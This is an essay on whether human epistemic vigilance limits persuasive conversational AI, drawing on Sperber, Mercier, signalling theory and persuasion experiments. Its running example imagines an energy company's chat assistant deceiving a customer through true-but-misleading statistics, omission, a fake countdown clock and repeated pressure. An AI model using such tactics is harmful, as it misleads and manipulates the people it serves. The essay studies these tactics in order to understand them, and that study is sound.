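# Epistemic vigilance as a defense against persuasive AI

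## The claim that people are hard to mislead, and the terms needed to test it

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental checks people use to decide how far to believe what others tell them. The idea comes from *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010). People depend on one another for most of what they know, but the interests of speaker and listener rarely coincide exactly, and a speaker can sometimes gain by misleading. Sperber and colleagues argued that listening would not be worth the risk if listeners had no defence. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the paper, has since argued that the public is much harder to mislead than many earlier scholars supposed.

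That argument was about human persuaders. It has to be examined again for conversational AI, meaning a system built on a large language model that exchanges messages with a person, because a company, a campaign or a government can now instruct such a system to argue for almost anything with a great many people at once. The claim that ordinary judgment will hold up against AI too has a strong form, that this judgment is enough protection on its own, and a modest form, that it limits what any persuader can do, human or machine.

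One well-documented case of an AI system talking large numbers of people into something harmful would refute the strong form of the claim, but not the modest form, since persuasion can have limits and still be considerable. To refute the modest form, a critic would have to show that the system's operator can influence people about as much as the operator wants, regardless of what those people already know or who they think is talking.

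Mercier came close to the strong form in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Asked whether language models would make public discussion worse, he answered that he did not think "we should worry". He added that he knew little about language models, and the interview predates the best experiments on them, so his view on that point is mainly of historical interest. He also conceded that a brilliant philosopher who could talk to every reader one by one would persuade far more of them than a book does, and doubted only that anyone could do this at scale. Simon (2026) defends a position closer to the modest form in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, arguing that AI systems can persuade, but that getting people's attention and then changing a settled view are harder than the experiments suggest.

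Mercier and Simon both rely heavily on attention in their arguments, and it must be distinguished from judgment. Someone who never opens a message has not judged it. If persuaders are weak because attention is scarce, their weakness is little evidence of how well people would judge a message if they read it.

### Vigilance, gullibility and error

Vigilance differs from suspicion in that it is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues call it the opposite of blind trust and compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians can trust strangers not to walk into them because everybody pays some attention to everybody else. Mercier's later term, open vigilance, emphasizes the benefit of checking. Because people check, they can accept surprising news from a good source or on a good argument, while a creature with no way of checking would have to ignore it. All this assumes that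 a listener can understand a message without accepting it, which Sperber and colleagues consider a basic feature of human communication.

Gullibility means believing without regard to evidence or source. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) describes the traditional charge as one of undue deference, a readiness to accept even harmful messages. A person can be wrong without being gullible. Suppose Marta owns a twelve-year-old gas boiler that still works, and her energy company's website has a chat assistant instructed to sell her a heat pump. If she checks the assistant's figures against a neighbour's bills, finds that they agree, and buys, she may still lose money because the price of electricity jumps. She would be wrong but not gullible. If she instead rejects accurate figures because the company profits from them, she is also wrong, but if anything too vigilant. Mercier thinks rejecting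 good information is the more common error today. A gullible Marta would have bought the heat pump whatever the figures were, and might have saved money by luck.

A test of gullibility has to vary the quality of the evidence or the source and check whether people's beliefs change accordingly. A count of false beliefs in a population does not measure how gullible it is.

People who are not gullible can still be influenced. Mercier points out that many products on a supermarket shelf are nearly identical, so a small discount or a pleasant advert can sensibly tip the choice. The shopper loses nothing, while the manufacturer gains a lot. A reviewer of his 2020 book at the blog Traditions of Conflict agreed, but added that if people respond to small cues whenever the stakes look low to them, others can exploit that. This objection is a problem for the strong form of the claim, though not the modest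 one, because choices with low stakes for each person, perhaps including the votes of undecided voters, can together have high stakes for everyone.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion, in Simon's narrow sense, means changing someone's mind by giving reasons or information that the person can inspect and reject. The assistant does this when it tells Marta what the pump costs to run, how large the government grant is, and where she can check both.

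*The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the traditional definition, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. If the assistant quotes last year's grant because nobody updated its data, it misleads Marta by mistake, and many philosophers would not call that deception. Deception also doesn't require a false statement. "Nine in ten of our customers would buy again" may be true while the company knows that nearly all of them live in new, well-insulated houses and that Marta does not. Philosophers call a true statement made in order to create a false belief a palter. The company can also deceive Marta by staying silent, for instance about the radiators she would have to replace.

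The definition is hard to apply to a language model because it is unclear whether a model intends or believes anything. The philosopher Thomas Carson's looser definition helps a little. It requires only that the deceiver intentionally cause the false belief and not believe it to be true, so it covers a speaker who has no view on whether it is true. It still requires an intention, but the intention of the people who wrote the model's instructions will often satisfy it. The question matters less for a test of vigilance, which measures whether Marta notices the falsehood, wherever it came from.

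Manipulation is the hardest of the terms to define. A workable definition is influence that works by deceiving listeners or bypassing their judgment, but philosophers have not agreed on one. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts the proposals into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure, and finds problems with each. If the assistant shows Marta a countdown clock for an offer that never expires, it is using trickery. If it asks her every morning for two weeks whether she has decided, she may give in even though she sees what it is doing and has been told nothing false. Most people would call that manipulation, but it fits the workable definition badly. The entry also raises the worry that someone might manipulate others even with accurate information, by choosing what to present.

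Writers use "persuasion" in different senses. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use it as the umbrella term for both rational persuasion, which works by evidence and sound argument, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. They acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good research on exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a similar distinction and notes that researchers disagree about where the line falls. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses the term more broadly still, counting deception, relationship-building and the capture of attention as persuasion. People who agree on every fact can therefore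 disagree about whether AI is "persuasive". A listener who is rationally persuaded may have been fully vigilant, whereas manipulation usually fools or bypasses that vigilance.

It also matters whether the influence changes a belief, an attitude or an action. Marta's belief is that a heat pump would cost her less to run, her attitude is how far she favours getting one, and her action is signing the contract. One often changes without the others. She may accept the figures but still dislike the noise, or come to favour getting a heat pump but never sign the contract.

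### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

Suppose researchers recruit a thousand householders like Marta and ask each to rate the idea of a heat pump from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). A random draw then sends half of them to talk with the assistant and the other half, the comparison group, to chat about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone gives a second rating. Because chance alone decided who went where, the two groups should be alike on average in everything except the conversation. The persuasive effect is the average difference between them:

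effect = average score after the AI conversation − average score in the comparison group

If the comparison group stays at 50 and the other group moves from 50 to 60, the effect is 10 points. If the comparison group instead rises to 52, perhaps because the week was cold or because people were asked twice, the effect is 8 points.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often convert effects to standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. If opinions on heat pumps have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 10 points is 0.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who talked to the assistant would then score higher than about 66 per cent of the comparison group. If people nearly agreed at the start and the standard deviation was only 10 points, the same effect would be a full standard deviation, and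 that person would score higher than about 84 per cent.

The same change in a group's average can come from very different changes in individuals. If the mean rating of a hundred people rises from 50 to 60 on a 100-point scale, each person may have moved 10 points. Alternatively, ninety may not have moved at all while ten went from 0 to 100, or half may have risen by 30 while the other half, annoyed, fell by 10. These differences matter for judging vigilance. In the first case everyone was swayed a little, perhaps for good reasons, while in the second nine people out of ten were not swayed at all and the tenth was completely won over. They also matter in practice, because a general shift of 10 points changes a yes-or-no decision only for people who were already near the line, while ten complete conversions change ten decisions.

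The 'effect' a persuasion study measures depends on its comparison group. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026), participants rated a question of policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, then either discussed it with an AI for at least five exchanges or turned over a set of information cards. The cards were also one-sided, so the experiments measure what conversation adds to slanted reading. That effect is probably smaller than one measured against no information at all. The measure also counts any change, whether an honest argument or a manipulative trick produced it, so the researchers record the model's use of manipulative tactics separately.

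After the final rating, their participants had two more tasks, an in-principle commitment and one involving money. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also included an experiment that counted real donations to a charity. These measures are closer to action than a rating on a slider, but a small donation at the end of a paid study is still a smaller commitment than signing a contract for a heat pump.

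### Where the positions part

The debate has four positions. Sperber, Mercier and those who follow them hold that people check both claims and sources, so attempts at mass persuasion mostly fail. Others, including the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, hold instead that people believe what they hear by default and examine it only when something prompts them to. On the demand-side account, false beliefs spread mainly because people want them or can use them, so persuaders meet existing demand more than they create it. Maynard (2026) proposes in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* that conversational AI may get past people's checks without lying, because of the same qualities that make it useful.

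The four positions overlap. Mercier uses demand to explain much of what looks like gullibility, and the philosophical paper *Belief* describes both a "remarkable gullibility" and a real ability to reject implausible or badly sourced information. The positions differ on six more specific questions.

One question is whether conversation succeeds where broadcast messages fail. Broadcast messages, such as leaflets, cannot answer objections. El-Sayed and colleagues expect AI to differ because it can adjust to each reply and work in small steps over a long exchange. But Mercier also thinks people reason best in conversation, so a large effect there would count against his view only if bad arguments produced it.

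Whether people can detect falsehood is therefore a separate question, and probably the more informative one. If listeners are vigilant, true claims should persuade them more than false ones, at least on subjects they know something about. If they believe by default, a fluent falsehood that triggers no suspicion should persuade them about as well as the truth.

Persuasion measured in experiments may not carry over to ordinary life, because experimenters pay people to read what the AI writes and nobody pays Marta to read it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies can all obtain a persuader better than any human, its effects ought to be visible outside the laboratory. Those who stress attention, habit and existing loyalties expect the effects to be smaller there.

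Vigilance may itself make people easier to mislead when a source has been reliable. A careful listener should check a source's record, and an assistant that has been right about Marta's bills for three years has earned some trust. But it can then mislead her once, on the decision with the most at stake, when she is less guarded because its record was good.

Fraud is the obvious counterexample to the claim that people are hard to mislead, since people do hand their savings to strangers. The dispute is over whether fraud is evidence that people in general readily believe what they are told, or an example of the second pattern in the arithmetic above, where most people resist and a few lose everything.

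The last question concerns influence without argument. Sperber and colleagues describe vigilance as working on what somebody communicates. If the energy company's assistant lists heat pumps first and boiler repairs on the third page, it has made no claim about either that Marta could check, but she may still end up with a heat pump.

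## Why communication could not have evolved among gullible listeners

Sperber and colleagues' first argument that people must be vigilant is evolutionary. It grew out of a debate among biologists over why animals signal to one another at all.

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, define a signal as a behaviour or bodily feature by which one individual influences another's behaviour by transmitting information. Following the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper, they stress that signals both inform and influence. Biologists disagreed about which of these matters more. Many early students of animal behaviour treated signalling as cooperation that benefited both animals, or even the whole species. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs rejected this view in a 1978 paper, *Animal Signals: Information or Manipulation?* They argued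 that natural selection favours behaviour that helps the animal performing it, so an animal should signal to make others do what suits it. They suggested that it is "probably better to abandon the concept of information altogether" (quoted in Searcy and Nowicki, 2005, *The Evolution of Animal Communication*). The ethologist Robert Hinde objected that they had attacked a straw man, since his colleagues had never believed that signals reveal exactly what an animal will do next.

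Receivers evolve too, which is a problem for pure manipulation. A bird that flees at every false alarm loses meals, so birds that ignore the alarm leave more offspring. Once most birds ignore it, giving the alarm achieves nothing. Krebs and Dawkins took this into account in a second paper in 1984. Noble's *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication* summarises their predictions. They expected conflicting interests to produce an arms race between manipulative signallers and sceptical receivers, with signals that take more and more effort to produce. They expected common interests to produce low-effort "conspiratorial whispers".

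Sperber (2001), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Testimony and Argumentation*, applied this reasoning to human speech. He starts from the premise that communication lasts only if speakers and listeners both gain from it in the long run. If talk mostly harmed listeners, selection would favour people who stopped listening, and speakers would have nobody left to influence. Their interests need only partly overlap for both to gain.

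Sperber then observes that listeners gain from messages that are true and useful, while speakers gain when listeners believe their messages and act on them, true or not. The truth often serves the speaker best, but sometimes a falsehood works better, and humans are unusually good at inventing falsehoods. A listener who believed everything would attract liars, while one who believed nothing would lose all the benefit of other people's knowledge. Since people talk constantly, Sperber concludes that listeners must adjust their trust in some way that leaves them better off on average.

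### Two thresholds

Suppose a neighbour tells a forager that there is honey in a tree across the ridge. If it is true and she goes, she gains 2, in whatever unit measures her chances of surviving and raising children. If it is false she loses 6, because she wastes the day and the neighbour meanwhile strips the fruit tree she had been watching. When a share *p* of such messages is true, acting on all of them brings her an average of

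2*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 6

which is above zero only if more than 75 per cent of the messages are true. At 90 per cent she gains 1.2 per message, and at 60 per cent she loses 1.2.

The forager needs signals to be what the biologists Searcy and Nowicki call "honest on average", meaning that a receiver does better by heeding them than by ignoring them. Signals can meet this standard even if many are lies, as long as the share of true messages exceeds the loss from believing a false one divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from believing a true one. If the forager lost only 1 by believing a false report, she would gain on average by believing a neighbour who told the truth 40 per cent of the time.

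The listener can also survive among speakers who lie more often if she can spot some of the lies. If 60 per cent of messages are true, she breaks even when she recognises half of the false ones and never rejects a true one.

For the neighbour, a successful lie gains 3. If somebody finds him out, he ends up 9 worse off, because people stop sharing meat with him. When listeners catch a share *c* of lies, a lie brings him an average of

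3(1 − *c*) − 9*c* = 3 − 12*c*

so lying stops paying once they catch more than 25 per cent. If an honest report would have earned him 1, perhaps in goodwill, lying is the worse choice as soon as they catch more than about 17 per cent.

Lying can therefore leave speakers worse off on average even when listeners miss most lies, as long as the penalty for being caught is large enough. The example also suggests why lying never quite disappears. If everybody told the truth, listeners would have no reason to check, and once they stopped checking, speakers could gain by lying again. Sperber likewise finds no stable solution when he sets out the payoffs for truthful and untruthful speakers and for trusting and distrusting listeners.

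### Why cheap words can be honest

For a long time, the leading explanation of honest signals was that they burden the signaler. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because a weak bird could not carry it. Alan Grafen gave this idea, known as the handicap principle, a mathematical form in 1990. It does little to explain honest speech, because talking takes almost no effort, and saying "there is honey across the ridge" takes no more effort when it is false.

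Lachmann and colleagues showed that the penalty for exaggerating can keep animals' signals honest, even if honest signallers suffer no penalty themselves. In their simplest model, an animal can advertise any quality up to its true one without harm, but dies if it advertises more. Every animal then advertises its true quality, and none is harmed. The researchers also proved that milder penalties can work, provided that the penalty rises steeply enough just above the honest signal.

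Their living example is the house sparrow's black bib, which costs little to grow and indicates how well the bird fights. Other sparrows attack a bird whose bib exaggerates its fighting ability. Sparrows can check this signal more easily than peahens can check a peacock's. A sparrow can test a rival by starting a fight, but a peahen cannot inspect a male's genes and learns about them, if at all, from her chicks. Some biologists have since gone further. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, call Zahavi's hypothesis altogether erroneous, and Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, attribute honesty to the potential cost of cheating.

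Language could hardly be kept honest the way a peacock's tail is, by making signals hard to produce. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a man asking a relative for food in a language of only six words: goat, rabbit, apple, one, two, three. The word "two" would have to be hard enough to say to stop him from asking for two goats when he needs one, but then asking for two apples would not be worth the effort. If listeners impose the penalty instead, they can base it on the whole sentence and what it led to.

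Human listeners punish falsehoods selectively. If a dealer says that a used car does 30 miles to the gallon and it does 20, the buyer may sue or ruin the dealer's reputation. If the dealer had said 10, the buyer wouldn't mind, though the statement is just as false. So punishment discourages only harmful falsehoods that people eventually notice. Language makes the punishment harsher, because the buyer can warn people who have never met the dealer. Lachmann and colleagues expect cheap talk to be least trustworthy in one-off encounters, on matters nobody can verify, and where the gain from deceit exceeds any likely penalty. They call their account a sketch and leave open why anyone takes the trouble to punish.

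Sperber's 2001 paper rejects the view that people can simply trust one another because reputation makes honesty the best policy in repeated dealings. This is a modern version of the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid's idea that nature gave humans matching dispositions to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. People go on believing spouses, colleagues and politicians whom they have caught lying. This is often sensible, because one lie is weak evidence about what the same person will say on another subject, and each person knows things that nobody else can tell. But it weakens the deterrent against lying. If the neighbour lost 3 instead of 9 when exposed, listeners would have to catch half of his lies before lying stopped benefiting him.

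### Honest speakers or vigilant hearers

Michaelian (2013), in *The Evolution of Testimony*, agrees that communication must be reliable to last, but attributes that reliability mainly to speakers. In experiments people tell lies from truths with about 54 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50, and Michaelian argues that such a weak filter cannot explain why testimony is reliable. Lying is rare mainly because it is hard and unpleasant. A liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent, hold back the truth and watch the listener's reaction, and most people also feel bad about lying and fear being found out later. Listeners can therefore safely believe by default, and examine a message deliberately only when a speaker behaves strangely.

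In the honey example, if such restraints on speakers keep 95 per cent of messages true, a forager who checks nothing gains 1.6 per message on average. Communication could have lasted among gullible listeners if something other than the listeners kept speakers mostly honest.

In his reply, *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013), Sperber argues that the honesty Michaelian relies on is largely an effect of vigilance, because listeners may disbelieve a lie at once or hold it against the liar later. Part of the dispute is over the word "vigilance", which Michaelian reserves for detecting a lie when it is told. He accepts that people often discover lies afterwards, but counts that as ordinary sensitivity to evidence.

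Grodniewicz's *Effective Filtering* separates the two questions, which seems the best way to settle most of the exchange. In real time, checking does not reliably stop a particular listener from believing a particular plausible lie, but it works in the long term because some listeners sometimes find out, which makes lying risky for everyone. The 54 per cent figure applies only to the real-time question and is not the catch rate that the honey example requires. Someone who judged by coin toss would catch half of all lies but also accuse half of the honest speakers, and a penalty that falls equally on liars and honest speakers gives nobody a reason to tell the truth. The forager who reaches the tree and finds no honey has much better evidence and needs no skill at reading faces.

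The remaining question is whether people would be honest even if nobody could find out. Grodniewicz cites a 2019 pooled analysis by Johannes Abeler and colleagues of 429 experiments with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. Participants made a random draw, such as rolling a die, and received more money for reporting a higher number. On average, they gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Michaelian could fairly claim this as evidence that speakers restrain themselves. However, the models that fit the data best assume that people want both to be honest and to appear honest, and wanting to appear honest presupposes an audience.

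Heintz, Karabegovic and Molnar (2016) suggest in *The co-evolution of honesty and strategic vigilance* that unselfish honesty evolved because wary people choose whom to cooperate with, and a person who really dislikes lying is a convincing partner. If that is right, even the discomfort people feel when they lie is a product of past listeners' vigilance. This is plausible, but the experiments with dice cannot distinguish it from the possibility that people are honest for some other reason.

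Much of a listener's protection comes from other people's reluctance to lie. Sperber can credit vigilance for that reluctance, but it is the collective vigilance of many listeners, and the protection weakens when the speaker has no reputation to lose.

### How much the argument proves

The evolutionary argument shows that something kept human messages good enough, often enough, for people to benefit from listening. It does not show that each listener is hard to fool, or that the checks people make are aimed at truth. Shieber, in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, accepts that people are vigilant but thinks they mainly monitor social status, as many animals without language do. Monkeys, for instance, will give something up to look at pictures of higher-ranking monkeys. Shieber probably overstates this, because a forager who kept walking to empty trees on the word of high-ranking neighbours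 would go hungry, even if it raised her social standing. But the evolutionary argument gives no reason to expect careful checking on subjects where a false belief does the believer little harm, and Shieber may well be right about those.

Communication can also benefit listeners on average while still causing heavy losses in some cases. Sperber himself expects a significant share of the beliefs people get from others to be false even when communication is working normally, since communication evolved partly to influence listeners. The argument therefore supports the modest claim that judgment limits what persuaders can do better than it supports the strong claim that judgment alone is enough protection.

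The average is also taken over ancestral conditions. Biologists speak of adaptive lag when an environment changes faster than selection can adjust inherited traits, so that a trait that once helped no longer does. Sperber makes a similar point about perception, where illusions are rare in natural surroundings and common in artificial ones. Michaelian suggests in a footnote that a strong readiness to believe may have suited people in small groups, where lies tended to come out, but may not suit people who often deal with someone only once.

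With the numbers above, suppose members of a small band eventually catch 40 per cent of lies. A liar then loses an average of 1.8 per lie, but gains an average of 1.8 among strangers who catch only 10 per cent. If lies become so common that only 60 per cent of messages are true, a listener who trusts as her ancestors did loses, on average, from each message.

People may also catch a larger share of deception in a new environment, since a written promise is easier to check than a remembered one. When their vigilance lags behind a change in environment, they can be too suspicious as well as too trusting. An explanation based on lag is of little use unless it specifies which cue or penalty people used to rely on and how it has changed.

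People also learn, and they do so much faster than they evolve. Grodniewicz discusses a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker in which a teenager called Ella, used to honest friends who blush when they fib, moves to a school full of practised liars. Her old skill at spotting lies fails her. Grodniewicz supposes that her skills would gradually adjust over some months, but doubts that anyone becomes good at catching lies as they hear them. Ella could still learn whom not to believe, as long as some of the lies came to light and she knew who had told them.

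## How people check what they are told

The evolutionary argument implies that listeners check speakers, but doesn't specify what they check. Sperber and colleagues distinguish checking a message's content from checking its source. In later work, including his 2017 review and his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier describes four main checks. People compare a claim with what they already believe, judge whether the speaker knows the subject, judge whether the speaker has good intentions toward them, and weigh any arguments the speaker gives.

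Suppose the energy company's assistant tells Marta that a heat pump puts three units of heat into a house for every unit of electricity it uses. This is roughly true of a good installation. It sounds to Marta like getting something for nothing, because her electric fan heater gives out no more energy than it takes in.

### Plausibility

Plausibility checking means comparing a claim with one's existing beliefs. Mercier considers it the most basic of the checks, and gives the example of being told there is an elephant in your backyard. Mercier, Majima and colleagues (2019) write in *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* that the more a claim conflicts with people's existing beliefs, the more likely they are to reject it.

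Nobody can compare each new sentence with everything they know. Sperber and colleagues suggest that understanding a claim gives people a rough check on it with almost no extra effort. To make sense of the assistant's claim, Marta has to think about heaters and electricity, and in doing so she notices that it contradicts something she believes. She can then reject the claim, correct her own belief, or, if she is confident in both the source and the belief, stop to decide which to give up. The check takes little effort because it uses only the few beliefs she has in mind, but this also makes it unreliable.

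Experiments on advice show how strongly people favour what they already think. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, asked 99 Americans to estimate life expectancy in eight countries. Participants then saw what they took to be another participant's answer and could revise their own. The researchers measured the weight of advice:

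weight = distance moved towards the advice ÷ distance between first answer and advice

Someone who starts at 60, sees 80 and settles on 65 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. Moving halfway, to 70, would be a weight of 0.5. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.23, close to the 20 to 30 per cent that such studies usually find. Psychologists call this underweighting of advice egocentric discounting, a term from a 2000 paper by Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger. In this study it reduced accuracy, because the answers attributed to the "other participant" were the correct figures.

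One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for anyone else's. To test this, Trouche and colleagues swapped the answers on one question without telling participants, showing them an arbitrary number as their own earlier answer and their real earlier answer as the advice. The 76 people who did not notice the swap gave the advice a weight of 0.39, so they still leaned towards the number they wrongly thought was theirs. The researchers propose that people have an evolved tendency to discount what others tell them unless they have some reason to accept it, because other people's interests differ from their own.

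Fear of being misled seems to explain only a little of why people discount advice. If it were the main reason, people should give much more weight to information that nobody chose to tell them. Watson and Morgan, in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, compared the two in an online game. The second player saw either a number that the first player had sent as advice or the first player's actual answer, which the second player had "spied". People moved 34 per cent of the way towards advice and 37 per cent towards spied answers, according to results reported by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* The rest of the discounting looks like a plain preference for one's own answer, which also limits a persuader's influence but is a cruder defence than vigilance.

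This defence also depends on already having an opinion. Trouche and colleagues cite an experiment by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel in which people who saw others' opinions before forming their own weighed those opinions with little bias. Marta has firm ideas about heaters but none about refrigerant gases, so she would resist a false claim about refrigerants much less.

### Competence

People can accept a claim that seems implausible if it comes from someone who ought to know. Marta might believe the figure if she heard it from a neighbour who installs heating systems. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Mercier says people keep track of who has had access to the relevant information and who has performed well in the past. For example, someone who has repaired your computer becomes the person you ask about computers.

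Children start checking what they are told at an early age. According to research reviewed by Sperber and colleagues, 16-month-olds notice when somebody uses a familiar word wrongly, and two-year-olds often try to correct statements they think are false. Three-year-olds prefer information from people who have been accurate in the past. In experiments modelled on Solomon Asch's studies of conformity, most three-year-olds trusted what they saw over the false judgments of several other people.

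Adults also use cruder signs, such as how trustworthy a face looks. In a study by Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov, people judged the trustworthiness of faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second. Their judgments correlated at 0.73 with those of people who had unlimited time. People evidently look for trustworthiness at once, but the correlation does not show that their judgments are accurate.

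Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments suggest how strongly signs of competence can influence people. A scientist at Yale asked participants to give another person electric shocks, which were fake. About a quarter of the participants who believed the shocks were real went to the highest voltage. The figure usually cited is about 60 per cent, but that includes many who suspected a set-up. Mercier emphasises that participants resisted, that the scientist had to give them reasons, and that trusting a Yale scientist was broadly sensible. That is fair, but those who believed the shocks were real and still went to the highest voltage did so on the basis of a white coat, a famous university and a few sentences about the importance of science.

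### Goodwill and interests

An expert can also lie, so people may discount a message according to what its source stands to gain, which researchers call motivational vigilance. Mercier separates a speaker's immediate incentives from longer-term ones. For example, you may trust your brother with your house keys but not his advice to fold when you are playing poker against him.

This check takes years to develop. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children’s vigilance towards deception*, ran three studies with children aged three to five. Three-year-olds already preferred information from a kind speaker to information from a mean one, but children did not understand that what a known liar said was false until they were four. They also began to recognise lies told with intent to deceive at around four, and kept improving for about two more years.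 Mascaro, Morin and Sperber (2017), in *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children’s difficulties in hiding, lying, and mistrusting*, argue that young children often miss deception because they take a trusting stance that helps them communicate. So, at least in this respect, children trust first and become wary of motives later.

For adults, Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, worked out how an ideal listener would treat a speaker's motives. In the model's later form, a speaker chooses what to say according to a mixture of two gains:

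speaker's aim = λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × speaker's gain

λ stands for benevolence and runs from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The listener then asks how likely this speaker would be to give the same advice if it were bad.

Suppose Marta thinks a heat pump and a new boiler are equally likely to be the better choice for her, and someone recommends the pump. In the table, λ is 0.8 for a friend and 0.2 for a stranger. The commission is worth as much to the adviser as the right choice is to Marta.

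| Adviser | Chance of recommending the pump if it is better for her | Chance if it is worse for her | Marta's belief that it is better, after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, no commission | 96% | 4% | 96% |
| Friend, on commission | 98% | 8% | 92% |
| Stranger, no commission | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| Stranger, on commission | 98% | 92% | 52% |

The last column is the first percentage divided by the sum of the two. A commission barely affects what Marta should learn from a friend's recommendation, but it makes a stranger's nearly worthless as evidence. The stranger's recommendation still isn't evidence against the pump, because a stranger on commission would recommend it either way.

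*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) tested the model on 626 American adults, who read about someone recommending a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit card version, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and earned a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants rated all sixteen combinations. They trusted advice less as the bonus rose, but the bonus mattered less when they thought the adviser cared about them. Their average ratings correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99. A second experiment, with 555 people, found that incentives increased trust when adviser and listener shared the payoff, which would not happen if listeners simply distrusted anyone with money at stake.

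This is good evidence that people can reason sensibly about a motive when they know of it. But the researchers told participants the exact bonus and had them compare four bonuses for the same adviser, so nobody could overlook it. Marta, however, may never ask whether her neighbour earns anything from the sale.

People also have trouble with some forms of deception that don't involve lying. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites work by Fang and colleagues, who found that listeners are not vigilant towards speakers who anticipate what listeners will infer beyond the literal words. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) asked people to guess the size and position of a hidden rectangle from clues. They found limits in how well people reasoned when the clues were random or deliberately misleading.

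### Arguments

A good argument can persuade a listener who doesn't trust the speaker at all. For example, the assistant might point out that Marta's fridge cools food by moving heat from it into the kitchen, which is why the back of the fridge feels warm. A heat pump moves heat indoors from the outside air in the same way, which takes less electricity than making the heat. Marta can check this against a fridge she has owned for years.

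According to Sperber and colleagues, a speaker who expects resistance argues by reminding the listener of beliefs that support the claim, so that rejecting it would be inconsistent. Dishonest speakers can do this too, so listeners' protection depends on whether they can tell strong arguments from weak ones.

Mercier's main evidence comes from short logical and mathematical problems that most people confidently get wrong. They usually change their minds once somebody explains the right answer. Several experiments on advice have also found that people discount each other's opinions less when they can exchange arguments. But the logical problems are an easy test, because anyone can verify the answers on the spot. Nobody can prove to Marta that she will save money over fifteen years, because that depends on future electricity prices.

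People also examine arguments more closely when they distrust the source than when they trust it. In *Beware of vested interests*, Copeland, Gunawan and Bies-Hernandez gave participants short logical inferences supposedly drawn by either a respected member of the community or a corrupt politician. Participants were equally good at accepting valid inferences from both, but better at spotting invalid ones from the politician.

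### What happens when the checks fail

In *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, an article for the magazine Reason, Mercier argues that our ancestors were probably hard to influence, since chimpanzees pay little attention even to a pointing finger, and that better checking let humans become more open. An older view holds that people started out credulous and later evolved more sophisticated defences in an arms race with ever better manipulators. On that view, the original credulity should return if exhaustion or distraction disables the newer defences.

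He compares this with diet. A koala eats only eucalyptus leaves and needs few ways of judging food. Rats and humans will try almost anything, and can do so because they are careful about what makes them ill. On this account, someone whose more sophisticated checks have failed becomes more stubborn, rejecting whatever doesn't fit their existing beliefs.

The claim makes sense if plausibility checking is the last check to fail, because the other checks mostly serve to overrule it. A tired Marta would still notice that getting three units of heat from one unit of electricity sounds wrong, but she couldn't follow the explanation about the fridge. Plausibility checking wouldn't protect her from a false claim that fits with what she already believes, such as that the grant ends on Friday.

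Mercier predicts that hurried or exhausted people are harder to persuade, but there is little direct evidence for this. Trouche and colleagues repeated their experiment with 50 people, whom they told to answer as quickly as possible. The 37 who noticed no trick gave ordinary advice a weight of 0.16, compared with 0.20 in an earlier experiment without the hurry. This fits Mercier's prediction, but the difference is small enough to be chance, and the hurry saved only about a second per answer. Mercier also cites the Korean War, when captors starved prisoners and deprived them of sleep to convert them to communism. Only 23 of about 4,400 American prisoners chose to go to China, and he thinks most or all of those feared a court martial at home. However, prisoners had good reason to distrust their captors, so their resistance is weak evidence of how tired people respond to someone they have no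 reason to suspect. In Daniel Gilbert's experiments, distracted people remembered false statements as true, which is evidence against Mercier's prediction.

Strong emotion does not seem to stop people from checking what they are told in any simple way. *Emotions in misinformation studies*, a 2024 paper, found that most people who felt angry after false news doubted its claims. But they may have been angry because they had spotted the falsehood.

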